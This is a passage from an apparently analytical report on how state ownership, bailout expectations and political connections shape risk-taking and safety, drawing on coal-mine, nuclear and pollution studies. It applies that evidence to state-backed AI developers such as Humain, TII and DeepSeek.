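The paper gives the first fall, from 0.041 to 0.026, as 58%, but that is the percentage increase from 0.026 to 0.041. The figures for politicians suggest that influence through people can matter as much as influence through shares. This is relevant to companies such as Ping An, where the chairman of a state shareholder sits on the board.

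Risk-taking could also affect state ownership. A government may prefer to keep its shares in steady companies, or may fail to find buyers for them. To address this, Boubakri and colleagues recorded ownership at the end of the first year of each four-year period, so that most of the earnings came later. They also estimated ownership and risk-taking jointly, allowing each to affect the other.

Their main remedy was an instrumental variable, one that affects risk-taking only through its effect on ownership. They chose an index of law and order because governments keep larger stakes in countries where law and order is weak. The part of state ownership that the index predicts was still associated with less risk-taking.

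This instrument is doubtful because weak courts and unreliable contracts can make companies cautious whoever owns them. Boubakri and colleagues respond that an earlier international study found no significant link between the index and risk-taking. But another paper led by Boubakri, *Political institutions, connectedness, and corporate risk-taking* (Boubakri, Mansi and Saffar, 2013), found that companies in 77 countries took more risk where political institutions were sound. It is therefore well established that companies with more state ownership take less risk, but less certain that state ownership is the cause.

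The link may also depend on the country. In the 2011 version, it was statistically significant only where corruption or the risk of the government seizing profits was high, which makes it a poor guide to the effects of a French or American government stake. The sample also left out formerly communist countries, so it contains no close counterpart to Russia's Sber.

### Banks and Vietnamese companies

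The result reverses for banks. *Post-Privatization State Ownership and Bank Risk-Taking* (Boubakri, El Ghoul and colleagues, 2019) matched privatized banks in 45 countries with similar listed banks that had never been state-owned. The privatized banks took more risk, especially those that were only partly privatized, and risk rose with the state's remaining share. This link was stronger during the global financial crisis, when rescue was most likely, and weaker where institutions and regulation were good. The paper attributes the result partly to soft budget constraints and partly to politicians' goals.

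*Banks' Risk-taking and State Ownership* also found that state-owned banks in nine Asian emerging markets had higher credit risk and more volatile returns than other banks between 2009 and 2017. A monitoring committee on the board reduced the difference, which suggests that internal checks can partly offset the owner's influence.

A bank's failure can bring down the rest of the economy, which makes rescue more credible for banks than for other companies. Politicians can also steer a state bank's loans toward their friends, as at Crédit Lyonnais. But soft budget constraints exist outside banking too. *State ownership and debt choice* reports that privatized companies with larger state stakes borrow more from banks, especially in countries where the government owns many of the banks. If such companies can borrow easily and still have steadier earnings, their managers' caution probably outweighs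 the temptation to take risks with cheap loans.

The balance may shift as the state's share grows. Nguyen (2025), in *The non-linear impact of state ownership on corporate risk-taking*, studied 577 nonfinancial companies on Vietnam's two stock exchanges from 2007 to 2017. The measure here was how much a company's share price moved from week to week, which managers cannot smooth as easily as reported profits. Nguyen used earlier values of the variables as instruments to limit reverse causation. With *S* as the state's share of the company, the estimated change in volatility is:

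−0.0535 × S + 0.0603 × S²

Volatility falls until the state owns about 44% and then rises. At its lowest, it is 0.012 below that of a company with no state owner, a gap equal to about 9% of the sample average. Nguyen explains that a government with a minority stake presses for its own goals while the other owners stay cautious, but a government with a majority stake can push the company into risky projects that the country needs. Nguyen cites an earlier study that found the same U-shape in the United Arab Emirates, where TII and G42 are based.

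Nguyen's formula implies that no company in the sample was more volatile than it would have been without its state owner, although Nguyen describes risk-taking beyond the turning point as excessive. Volatility returns to the level of a company without state shares only when the state owns about 89%, and the largest state stake in the sample was 82.5%. For the part of volatility that general market movements do not explain, the turning point is 38% and volatility returns to its starting level at 76%.

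A simpler test in the same paper is harder to reconcile with this. In that test, majority state-owned companies had volatility 0.0129 higher than all the others, about a tenth of the average. The difference could also arise because few shares are left to trade when the state holds most of them, so a small number of orders can move the price sharply.

### Financial risk and accident risk

These studies measure swings in earnings, share prices and bank losses, not accidents. Using them to predict safety assumes that financially cautious companies are also careful about physical safety, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

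A state coal mine that stopped replacing its gas detectors would save the same amount every year, so its profits would be slightly higher and just as steady. If the chance of an explosion doubled from 1% to 2% a year, the mine would still have a 92% chance of going four years without one, and a study of its earnings would probably classify it as cautious. If the state paid for the damage, even an explosion might barely show in the mine's accounts.

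A company can also have volatile earnings and still be careful about safety. A drug company may run its clinical trials with great care, but its profits may swing wildly because they depend on a few of those trials. Safety measures can make earnings less stable. A factory that shuts down for a month after finding a fault loses a month's sales, and an AI developer that cancels a release over a bad test result would likewise have a worse quarter than one that ignores the result.

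Financial caution and physical safety can therefore rise together, move in opposite directions or be unrelated. Death and pollution records are a more direct measure of how state companies treat physical danger. The financial studies are useful for AI because they show that rescue and career pressure both affect managers' decisions, but they do not justify lowering estimates of a state-owned lab's accident risk by 37%.

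### Which AI developers could expect a rescue

Some governments have much stronger reasons than others to save a developer. The judgments below rest on ownership and national interests, not on promises.

| Developer | Possible rescuer | Reason to help | Likelihood of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| TII | Abu Dhabi's government | The institute is part of the state | Very high |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund | The fund created it to carry out a national plan | Very high |
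| China Telecom's AI unit | China Telecom and the central government | Its parent is a state company | High |
| Sber | The Russian state | It is the country's largest bank | High for the bank, less certain for its AI work |
| DeepSeek | State funds and telecom operators | National importance and existing investments | Moderate |
| Mistral | The French state | Europe has few alternatives | Moderate |
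| OpenAI | The US government | Many lenders and suppliers depend on it | Disputed |

So whether a government rescues an AI developer depends less on its shares in the developer than on how much the developer's failure would harm it. DeepSeek's state investors have a claim on only about 5% of its profits, but the Chinese government might rescue it even if they had none. A division such as Google DeepMind can turn to its rich parent company for help before it needs a government.

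Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, set off a public dispute in November 2025 when she said that a federal "backstop" could help attract the investment needed for AI computing. According to SpaceDaily's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), the company's planned expansion would cost more than $1 trillion, and Friar said federal loan guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing". Lenders charge more interest because nobody knows how long a data center full of AI chips will remain useful. With a guarantee, they would accept a lower rate because the government would repay them if OpenAI could not.

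Friar soon withdrew the suggestion, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", as Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reported. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Within hours, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) quotes the post.

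Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, suspected OpenAI of deliberately becoming so entangled with the government and the economy that the government would have to rescue it. In a letter to the White House on November 18, she pointed out that OpenAI had asked the administration to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers. It had also asked for grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, a law for supporting industries that matter to national security. OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar of revenue.

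The letter shows that OpenAI wanted public help with its financing, but it does not prove that the company had such a strategy. A company can ask for cheap loans without planning to fail. The denials, however, do little to rule out a bailout, because of the commitment problem that Kornai and colleagues discuss. An official loses nothing by refusing a bailout while the company is growing. If a collapse threatened banks, pension funds and chipmakers, the same government would have strong reasons to offer one.

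Opponents of a rescue are trying to make a government refusal more credible. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. A year after the backstop dispute, as markets weakened, the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asked Democrats to rule out public money under any circumstances. A party's pledge would make a rescue politically harder, though a later Congress could ignore it.

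Government shareholding has since become part of the debate over bailouts, as the title *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) suggests. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the idea in June. In July, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) carried a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. A 5% stake would give the government little extra financial reason to rescue OpenAI, but voters might find it harder to accept the failure of a company they partly owned.

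A government could also acquire shares in a company by rescuing it. The state would then own companies that had been in financial trouble, the opposite of what happens when a government keeps its safest companies during privatization. A future study might therefore find that state-backed AI developers took more financial risks, even if the state had no influence on those risks.

### Risk in research, release and security

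A loan guarantee for data centers covers unpaid debts but does not pay the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack, so it would not directly lower the developer's costs from such an attack. It would mainly encourage the developer to buy more computing power and train larger models sooner. It could also improve safety by reducing the pressure to release a product quickly to repay expensive loans. The effects of rescue and career pressure therefore need to be assessed separately for each kind of risk.

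The main financial risk in research is an expensive training run that produces a disappointing model. A state lab with a soft budget can afford such a failure. Its managers may still copy methods that worked elsewhere, since officials are unlikely to blame them for following the industry's leaders. Copying makes surprises less likely, but it leaves less room for new safety methods. Work on such methods is as likely to fail as other research, and its successes are harder to show to a minister.

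The harm from a bad release can become public within hours, so managers who fear scandal have reason to test a model before releasing it, above all for answers that would embarrass the government. But if officials have announced a launch date, a delay is the more visible failure, and the same fear leads managers to release the model sooner.

Security failures often go unnoticed, because a thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, without removing the original. The theft may not change the developer's earnings either. A state owner has strong reasons to guard against foreign spies, and a soft budget makes that protection affordable. Detection is the weak point, because a manager who would be punished if a theft were discovered has little reason to search hard for one.

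### Predictions for safety investment

A developer with majority state ownership will probably spend a smaller share of its budget on preventing severe harm to outsiders than a private developer with similar models, because the state can absorb losses after a disaster and managers are likely to concentrate on failures that officials would notice. Confidence in this prediction is low, around 60%. Security against foreign spies is a likely exception. The prediction would fail if the state treated safety as a goal in its own right and funded it in advance, since a budget the state will top up can fund long tests and delayed releases as easily as reckless projects. The financial studies provide little evidence either way because they disagree about majority ownership and do not measure accidents.

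A small state stake will probably make little difference to safety investment (moderate confidence, around 75%). Nguyen's formula implies that a 5% stake would lower share-price volatility by about 2% of its average, and figures in the 2011 privatization study imply that it would lower earnings volatility by about 4%. Even if safety followed financial caution exactly, changes of that size would be hard to detect. The prediction does not apply to a golden share that lets the government block or order a release, or to a stake that comes with a credible promise of rescue, because control over releases or the promise of rescue matters more than the size of the stake.

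## Accident and pollution records under state ownership and political connections

Records of deaths and accidents in mining and nuclear power go back decades, and China has long had both state-owned and private coal mines.

### Chinese coal mines by owner

China has three main types of coal mine. Key state mines are large, and the central government oversaw them until 1998, when the provinces took over. Local governments run a second group of state mines. Township and village mines belong to rural communities or individuals, and most individually owned ones have fewer than ten workers.

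Shaoguang Wang, in *Regulating Death at Coalmines* (2006), traced deaths in key state, local state and township mines. Local state mines consistently had higher death rates than key state mines, and township mines were far more dangerous than either. In the 1990s, 4,000 to 5,000 miners died in township mines every year, about three-quarters of all deaths in the industry.

Estimates of the gap in death rates between township and state mines vary. Wang puts the rate per million metric tons of coal almost ten times higher in township mines. But township mines produced about half of China's coal in the mid-1990s, so if they had three-quarters of the deaths, their rate would be only three times as high. *Occupational Safety in China's Coal Mining Industry*, which covers 1950 to 2010, gives figures in between. After 1980, state mines typically had about two deaths per million tons, while other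 mines had more than twelve in some years.

Much of this gap has little to do with who owned the mines. Safety equipment has fixed costs, which are higher per ton at a small mine. A gas-monitoring system that costs $100,000 a year adds 10 cents to the cost of each ton at a mine producing a million tons, but $10 at a mine producing 10,000. Owners of small mines also feared that the government would close their mines, so they wanted quick profits. Their managers often knew little about safety. Of the 8,512 who took a qualifying exam in 2002 and 2003, only 49% passed.

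*Occupational Safety in China's Coal Mining Industry* lists coal seams among the reasons for the higher death rate outside the state sector, along with weaker finances, management and skills. But many old state mines are more than 1,000 meters deep and extremely hot, which should make them more dangerous than shallow village pits.

Counting deaths per ton also makes mines with better machines look safer. Suppose two mines each employ 1,000 people and have one death a year, so their miners face the same risk. If one produces a million tons with machines and the other produces 200,000 with hand tools, the second has five times as many deaths per ton.

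*Financial Leverage and Employee Death* (Nie and Zhao, 2015) compares more similar companies. Its 22,076 yearly records from 2001 to 2006 include state coal companies and the larger private ones, but leave out the smallest mines. A fully state-owned company had about 26% more deaths than a company with collective or corporate owners, after controlling for size, debt, age and several other factors. The study counted total deaths rather than deaths per miner, so a state company that employed more miners for the same assets would look worse even if each miner were equally safe. When Nie and Zhao compared each company only with itself over time, the link between state ownership and deaths was too weak to distinguish from chance, though they could use only about a tenth of the records in that test.

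The large advantage of state mines therefore seems to come mostly from their size, equipment and skills, which either a state or a rich private owner can supply.

Safety also varies greatly among state mines, so state ownership alone is a poor guide to how safe a particular mine is. *Occupational Safety in China's Coal Mining Industry* describes two in Huaibei. One, with 4,443 employees, put safety first in hiring, training and pay, and had no accidents from 2004 to 2009. The other, with 1,120 employees, focused on controlling costs and had several accidents in those years. Its workers broke safety rules more than four times as often in total, or more than sixteen times as often per employee. A comparison of two mines cannot prove that management caused the difference.

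The worst accidents follow a different pattern from the average death rate. In the same study's records of major accidents from 2000 to 2010, state mines had 34% of the accidents but about 58% of the deaths. On average, a major accident in a state mine killed almost three times as many people as one in any other mine, probably because more people work underground in a large mine. This matters for AI because the greatest concern there is a rare disaster. A large, well-equipped developer may have fewer failures per user and still be the most likely source of the worst one.

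### How state mines became safer and more dangerous

Changes within the state sector are more informative than differences between owners, because ownership stayed the same while deaths rose and fell. In the early 1950s, about 700 people died in state mines each year. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrial growth, coal output doubled in 1959 and rose another 37% in 1960. Deaths rose faster, to 5,098 and then 6,036. Wang suggests that eager local governments had opened hundreds of mines with little thought for safety.

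The effect was the opposite in the 1980s, when the state paid directly for much of its mines' safety equipment. It spent 1.15 billion yuan on new and improved equipment between 1981 and 1985. Deaths in key state mines fell from 2,183 in 1979 to 978 in 1990, and in local state mines from 1,970 to 1,016.

After 1988, a charge on each ton of coal replaced the direct payments. This worked while the government still controlled coal prices and the money from the charge. But from 1993, mines gained more freedom over their spending and faced stronger competition. Between 1996 and 2000, state mines were supposed to invest 840 million yuan a year in ventilation and the prevention of gas, dust and fire accidents, but they invested only about 400 million. Some also handed shafts to subcontractors, whose short-term contracts gave them little reason to stop production for repairs. The long fall in deaths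 largely stopped.

Soft budget constraints can make managers careless because they expect to be rescued, but in these mines the end of subsidies led managers to cut safety. The subsidies protected miners as long as the state reserved the money for equipment and could check how mines spent it. A general promise to cover losses would not have limited how mines used the money or let the state check their spending.

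An owner can also leave a company short of money even if it does not intend to close it. Nie and Zhao note that the government held down coal prices to help power producers, which left state mines with little profit to invest in safety. Debt had a similar effect. An increase of ten percentage points in a company's debts as a share of its assets was associated with about 4% more deaths, and indebted companies invested less in equipment. The state-owned Huangling Mining Group, whose debts exceeded its assets, had three accidents in 2004 that killed 25 people.

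Death rates later fell both inside and outside the state sector. According to *Occupational Safety in China’s Coal Mining Industry*, the rate in state mines dropped from about two deaths per million tons to less than one from 2006 onward. The rate in other mines fell by about two-thirds from earlier peaks of more than twelve, but was still 4.32 in 2010.

State ownership is unlikely to explain the fall in deaths outside the state sector. From 2003 the central government closed illegal mines and tightened supervision, and in 2005 it began a three-year campaign aimed at small mines. Closing the most dangerous mines lowers the average death rate even if no other mine improves, so the figures overstate how much safer the remaining mines became. They still show that a determined government can reduce deaths in companies it doesn't own.

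### Companies with political connections

Officials can also weaken safety in companies they do not own by failing to inspect them. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied this among listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries, such as mining, chemicals, metals and construction. Their data include 1,332 deaths from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the company's city, or a provincial or central official of at least equal rank. They recorded connections at the end of the previous year, so the executive was in place before any accident.

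| | Connected | Unconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 workers each year | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Chance of a reported major safety violation in a year without deaths | 0% | 4.6% |
| Chance of a reported major safety violation in a year with deaths | 16% | 15.8% |

The death rate in connected companies was 3.5 times as high. Part of the difference could reflect industry or size, so Fisman and Wang also looked at companies where connected executives arrived or left. These companies averaged 0.039 deaths per 1,000 workers in years without a connected executive, and the rate was about 0.05 higher in years with one, with other factors held constant. The death rate therefore typically fell by more than half when the connected executive left.

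One possible reason is that inspectors leave connected companies alone until someone dies, and then treat them like any other. The evidence for this comes from violations, only at companies whose connections changed, and is weaker than the evidence on deaths. Major violations were rare in the press reports that Fisman and Wang used, and a difference of 4.6 percentage points could have arisen by chance.

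Investors reacted as if a fatal accident ended a company's protection. Over the next 30 trading days, the shares of connected companies fell by more than eight percentage points relative to those of unconnected ones. Connected companies were also less likely to still have a connected executive after a year with deaths (45%) than after a year without them (64%). The executives suffered less than their companies. In 19 of 26 cases where a company lost its connection after a fatal accident, the executive moved to another senior post.

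Companies do not hire executives at random, so other explanations remain possible. A company planning dangerous work might hire a former mayor to deal with the consequences. Fisman and Wang argue that investors would then be less alarmed by an accident at such a company, but they were more alarmed. Bad management is also unlikely to be the explanation, because connected companies were more profitable. But a company might hire a former mayor to win permits for a rapid expansion, and the expansion could cause the deaths.

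From 2005, some Chinese provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred safety regulators and other local officials from promotion if they missed their safety targets. In provinces that adopted the rules during the study, the death rate later fell by 86% in connected companies and by 30% in others. Deaths were already falling across China, but the larger fall in connected companies fits the idea that officials had been lenient with them.

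The rules may have had a side effect. In provinces that had them, connected companies were about 15 percentage points less likely than others to be fined for pollution, a gap that did not exist elsewhere. Fisman and Wang suspect that companies began using their connections to avoid environmental rules instead. The evidence is tentative, but it matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning that rewarding one measurable task draws effort away from other tasks.

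### Connections and ownership in Chinese AI

Political connections and state ownership often occur together, but inspectors may not want to offend a company's political contact even if the state owns none of the company's shares. State ownership was almost 80% higher on average in the connected companies Fisman and Wang studied, so they controlled for it. Connections were still linked to deaths, while state ownership did not consistently predict them.

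Evidence on political connections is more relevant to most of China's private AI developers than evidence on state ownership. State investors have few votes at DeepSeek, and ten of the fifteen "national champions" that Cheng and Lim examined have no state equity, but most large private companies have ties to the party-state. If the finding on connected companies also holds for AI, a well-connected developer would face few critical inspections before its first visible accident and lose its protection afterwards, so a clean record before the accident would be weak evidence of its safety.

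Fisman and Wang's findings may not apply to AI developers. They counted executives as politically connected if they were former senior officials, whereas founders such as Pony Ma and Robin Li are entrepreneurs who later received seats in political bodies. In addition, more than 90% of the connected executives came from city governments. A former vice-mayor may intimidate a local safety board, but probably has much less influence over the Cyberspace Administration of China, which answers to the central leadership.

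### Profit and safety at US nuclear plants

In American nuclear power, the pursuit of profit did not make dangerous work more dangerous, though the Chinese records might suggest that it would. Around 2000, after several states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned the market price for their electricity. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

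Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. This comparison removes nationwide trends. The outcomes included fires, workers' exposure to radiation, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction. Safety did not worsen at the sold reactors and may have improved, even though they produced considerably more electricity.

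Hausman attributes the result to the cost of a shutdown. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor shuts down for 30 days, it loses 720,000 megawatt-hours of output. At a margin of $20 per megawatt-hour, the owner loses $14.4 million before paying for any repairs. The utilities probably had less incentive to avoid shutdowns, because regulators set their prices to cover their costs.

The improvement is uncertain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods used to study unplanned shutdowns. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. It is therefore safer to conclude that the sales did no measurable harm than that they made reactors safer.

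The comparison also doesn't show how state and private owners differ. Private investors owned most of the utilities too, so the change was in how owners earned money. Hausman also notes that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that the result depends on a strict regulator with the power to shut unsafe plants. An owner whose plant is about to close might skip repairs because it has little future income to protect.

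Before 2005, Chinese coal mines paid at most 230,000 yuan in compensation and fines for each miner killed, so they had little financial reason to prevent deaths. By Nie and Zhao's figures, a mine could expect about three deaths and a gross profit of about 100 million yuan for every million tons of coal. The deaths would have cost it less than 1% of that profit, far less than the cost of better ventilation.

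AI developers have a commercial reason to prevent failures that customers notice, because an unreliable coding assistant loses subscribers, much as a nuclear plant loses sales when its reactor stops. The market does not penalize developers for harm to outsiders, so preventing that harm would require a regulator with the power to penalize them. AI developers do not yet face inspections as regular and intrusive as those at nuclear plants.

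### Environmental scores of state-owned companies

Research on the environment is more favorable to state ownership. Hsu, Liang and Matos's *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* compared listed companies in 45 countries and found that state-owned ones did more about environmental issues, especially in the energy industry. A government gains from cleaner air and secure energy supplies even when the company does not, so it has a reason to pay for them. Hart and colleagues' model would predict this result for an owner that cares about harm to outsiders.

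The result is based on environmental ratings, which combine what companies do with what they publish. A company may score higher for having a climate policy, a target and an environmental report, as well as for lower emissions. If two steelworks pollute equally, but one belongs to a state that requires its companies to publish environmental plans, the state-owned one could receive the higher score. The large differences in the energy industry may reflect real investment, but testing that would require measured emissions from similar plants.

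A company may avoid pollution fines because it is clean or because inspectors spare it. Some mine owners have hidden deaths, but deaths are still harder to misreport than fines or scores. The mining records are therefore stronger evidence than the scores, even though they cover fewer countries.

Ratings of AI developers have the same problem when they reward published policies. A state-owned developer can produce a thorough safety framework if its government wants to appear responsible, and the framework will raise the developer's score before anyone knows whether it would delay a release.

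### Which of the conditions for safe operation hold for AI

State ownership was associated with safer mines when the state supplied capital for safety and could check how managers used it. Funding differs less between state-owned and private AI developers. Humain and TII can afford extensive testing, but so can Google DeepMind. A state owner's money would matter more if a private developer were short of cash or deeply in debt, because its managers would be tempted to cut safety spending, like the owner of a mine or reactor that may soon close. Even then, the state's money would have to be reserved for safety, since a developer can use the same chips to test one model or train the next.

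A death in a mine is also easy to notice, confirm and trace, because the victim has a family and an employer. AI harms vary much more in how easy they are to detect. Officials will quickly notice a chatbot that insults their leader, but they may never learn that a criminal used it to write malware. Punishing managers for visible failures would therefore improve only some parts of safety.

The promotion rules influenced officials as well as companies, and this condition is the hardest to reproduce for AI. Governments can set targets for deaths because deaths can be counted, but AI has no accepted measure of harm that a government could use to judge a regulator. A government could more easily hold a regulator responsible for whether required tests took place, though that is a much weaker guide to safety. Meanwhile, officials who promote AI can point to investment and the number of users, which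 are easy to count.

A state owner's demand for output can override all these conditions, as it did during the Great Leap Forward. A race to develop AI could have the same effect.

The mining evidence thus gives little reason to expect state ownership to make an AI developer safer. Confidence in the earlier prediction of lower spending on preventing severe harm to outsiders remains at about 60%. There would be good reason to abandon that prediction for a country where safety had separate funding that managers could not divert and where officials' careers suffered after an accident.

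## When a government both owns and regulates a developer

If a government owned an AI developer and had AI safety rules to enforce, it might enforce them less strictly against its own company than against a private one. A government that owns a coal mine has the same conflict of interest, because it also employs the inspectors who can close the mine.

### Why a government might go easy on its own company

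The argument needs four premises, which do not hold equally well for every form of ownership.

A government that owns shares in a developer loses money when a safety order lowers the developer's value. If an order delays a model and lowers that value by $10 billion, a government with 5% of the shares loses $500 million, and one with all of them loses the full $10 billion. But a government that gave equal weight to everyone's interests would count the whole $10 billion loss even if it owned nothing. Shares therefore distort a government's decision only if officials care more about the treasury's money, or about a success they can claim, than about private losses or harm spread across the public.

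A government that owns an AI developer must also enforce the rules on it. If ministers appoint both the company's directors and the head of the regulator, an inspector who orders a costly delay is working against their own superiors. A regulator can resist ministers more easily if its head has a fixed term and ministers cannot cut its budget.

Fines must return to the public purse. If *s* is the state's share of the company, then:

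treasury's net gain from a fine = (1 − s) × fine

A $100 million fine leaves the treasury $100 million better off if the company is private, $95 million if the state owns 5%, and no better off if the state owns all of it. A small state stake therefore barely changes what the government gains from a fine. Managers may dislike a fine that shrinks their budget even when the state gains nothing from it, but the state removes that deterrent too if it tops up the budget afterwards.

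Finally, the company must be able to appeal to politicians. The head of a state-owned company can ask a minister to call off an inspection. Private companies lobby too, and a famous founder may have better access to a president than the director of a minor state laboratory.

If all four premises hold, we would expect state-owned companies to break more rules and regulators to punish them less. Researchers can test this using American environmental law, because public and private plants do the same work under the same rules.

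### Public and private polluters in the United States

The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro made this comparison in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016). According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, they used Clean Air Act records from 2000 to 2011 for more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals, and Safe Drinking Water Act records from 2010 to 2013 for more than 4,200 water utilities.

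| Facilities | Outcome | Public compared with private |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals | Out of compliance | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals | High-priority violation | 20% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals | Punitive sanction after a violation | 1% less likely |
| Power plants and hospitals | Fine after a violation | 20% less likely |
| Water utilities | Health violations | 14% more |
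| Water utilities | Monitoring violation | 29% more likely |
| Water utilities | Formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely |

These are relative differences. If 10% of private plants were out of compliance, a rate 9% higher would be 10.9%, not 19%.

Public and private facilities differ more clearly in their violations than in how they were punished. Regulators were much less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals than private ones, but almost as likely to impose some kind of sanction. They seem to have avoided fines specifically, which fits the premise about public money. *Environmental Regulation* (Teodoro and Konisky, 2015) says that a fine on a public agency "penalizes the same public that the regulator serves".

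A water utility commits a monitoring violation when it fails to test its water or report the results as required. Utilities that skip tests find fewer health problems, so the true gap in health violations could be larger than 14%.

Konisky and Teodoro give two reasons for the pattern. First, compliance is harder for public bodies, because they need political support to raise money for better equipment, and voters may resist higher water bills. A private company can often pass the cost on to its customers if its competitors must comply too. Second, public bodies face weaker penalties for violations. They can sometimes delay or avoid paying fines, and regulators may sympathize with their tight budgets. Regulators also cannot credibly threaten to close a city's only water supplier or, in their example, to put the US Navy out of business.

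Only part of this explanation applies to AI. Humain and TII can afford testing, and a regulator could more easily shut them down than a water utility because their customers could switch to another model. But a government that had announced a national AI champion would be reluctant to shut it down, even if its customers had alternatives.

The study is also an imperfect test of the conflict between owning and regulating. Cities and local districts own most public water utilities in the United States, while federal and state agencies enforce the rules. When a federal regulator fines a city, the federal government loses no money. The conflict should be stronger when one government owns the utility and employs the regulator, so the American figures could understate it.

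Research on water pollution provides some evidence to the contrary. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarizes a study by the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson of how facilities behave after a regulator punishes them. They used monthly records from September 1997 to January 2016 for 728 private and 1,787 government facilities, all classed as major, in six states. The government facilities included 1,346 municipal sewage plants and 441 others, such as public hospitals and power plants.

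Earnhart and Jacobson found that government facilities committed fewer violations after an enforcement action, but they found no significant effect at private facilities. The private sample was less than half as large, so a small effect there would be harder to detect. The drop at government facilities contradicts the idea that public managers have no reason to care about punishment. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that these managers may respond for reasons other than money. A manager might also use an official violation notice to persuade a city council to pay for repairs.

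The study also found large differences within the public sector. Municipal sewage plants broke discharge limits more often than private facilities, and Earnhart and Jacobson think this was partly for reasons outside the plant managers' control. Regulators took action against these plants more often than against private ones, so they were not generally lenient toward public owners. The other government facilities had fewer discharge violations than private ones and received less attention from regulators.

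The two studies are compatible if public facilities break more rules than private ones in some fields but respond when a regulator acts. A state-owned AI developer might also obey a formal order, especially a public one that embarrassed its managers. It is less certain that the government's regulator would issue one.

### When owner and regulator serve the same government

China's central state companies are closer to the AI case. Researchers usually blame local officials for protecting polluters that provide local jobs and taxes. Sarah Eaton and Genia Kostka, in *Central Protectionism in China* (2017), argue that the central government protects its own companies too. A local environmental bureau may regulate a plant whose parent company has far more political power than the bureau. The heads of the largest central companies hold the rank of vice-minister and can take a dispute to the central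 government.

Central state companies are concentrated in polluting industries such as oil, steel and electricity, so a high number of violations would not by itself prove that anyone protects them. But a local inspector might hesitate to act against them because of the difference in rank. A provincial office would have difficulty disciplining China Telecom, a central state company that develops AI models, for the same reason. The Cyberspace Administration of China is a central body and would not face the same gap in rank.

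The United States let a single agency own, operate and regulate its nuclear weapons plants for four decades. The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Department of Energy, set most of the safety rules, hired contractors to run the plants and inspected the results. In 1974 Congress gave civilian nuclear power a separate regulator because it thought one agency should not both promote and police the industry, but this change did not cover the weapons plants.

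Plants such as Hanford in Washington State and Rocky Flats near Denver contaminated soil and water, and the remaining cleanup will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The owner's inspectors had not investigated environmental crimes at Rocky Flats, so the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant in 1989 to do so. The contractor later pleaded guilty.

Self-regulation was only one cause of this damage. The plants also worked in secret and under pressure to build weapons quickly, and private factories of the 1940s and 1950s polluted freely too. But a state AI project with military aims could combine self-regulation, secrecy and pressure to work quickly, and the secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice a problem.

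Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to give independent advice on the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants. The board can investigate and make recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject, but it can't fine the department or close a plant. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the board's access to information and staff, and the next year Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access. An outside body with weak powers can still be useful, but it may need a legislature to defend it against the agency it oversees.

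### Which AI developers are in this position

The overlap between owner and regulator is greatest in the Gulf. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both Humain and the Public Investment Fund, which owns it. He also chairs the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which oversees the kingdom's AI policy. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and the council that sets the emirate's AI policy. Officials at either policy body would have to overrule their own chairman to stop one of these companies from releasing a model.

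Foreign regulators could provide oversight that these governments do not control. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to models that developers place on the European market. Its reach depends on whether the developer wants European customers, and foreign regulators may favor their own national champions. Sovereign immunity, the rule that limits lawsuits against states in foreign courts, could be another obstacle.

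In China, the Cyberspace Administration oversees the registration of public AI models and also controls a fund with small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. These stakes seem to strengthen it as a regulator. A 1% stake brings little financial gain, but such a "golden share" can give the regulator access to a company's decisions that ordinary inspections would not. The effect on safety depends on what the regulator wants, since it could use this access to prevent dangerous releases or to remove political criticism from a chatbot's answers.

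DeepSeek has a different state shareholder, the National AI Industry Investment Fund. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang writes in The Wire China that the fund began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan from the government's semiconductor fund, which was set up to make China less dependent on foreign chips. Zhang argues that the state is investing in DeepSeek so that the company's models fit Chinese hardware more closely. If so, ordering DeepSeek to withdraw a model could reduce demand for Huawei's chips. That would give the government a reason to be lenient even if it did not own its stake in DeepSeek, which is a fraction of a percent.

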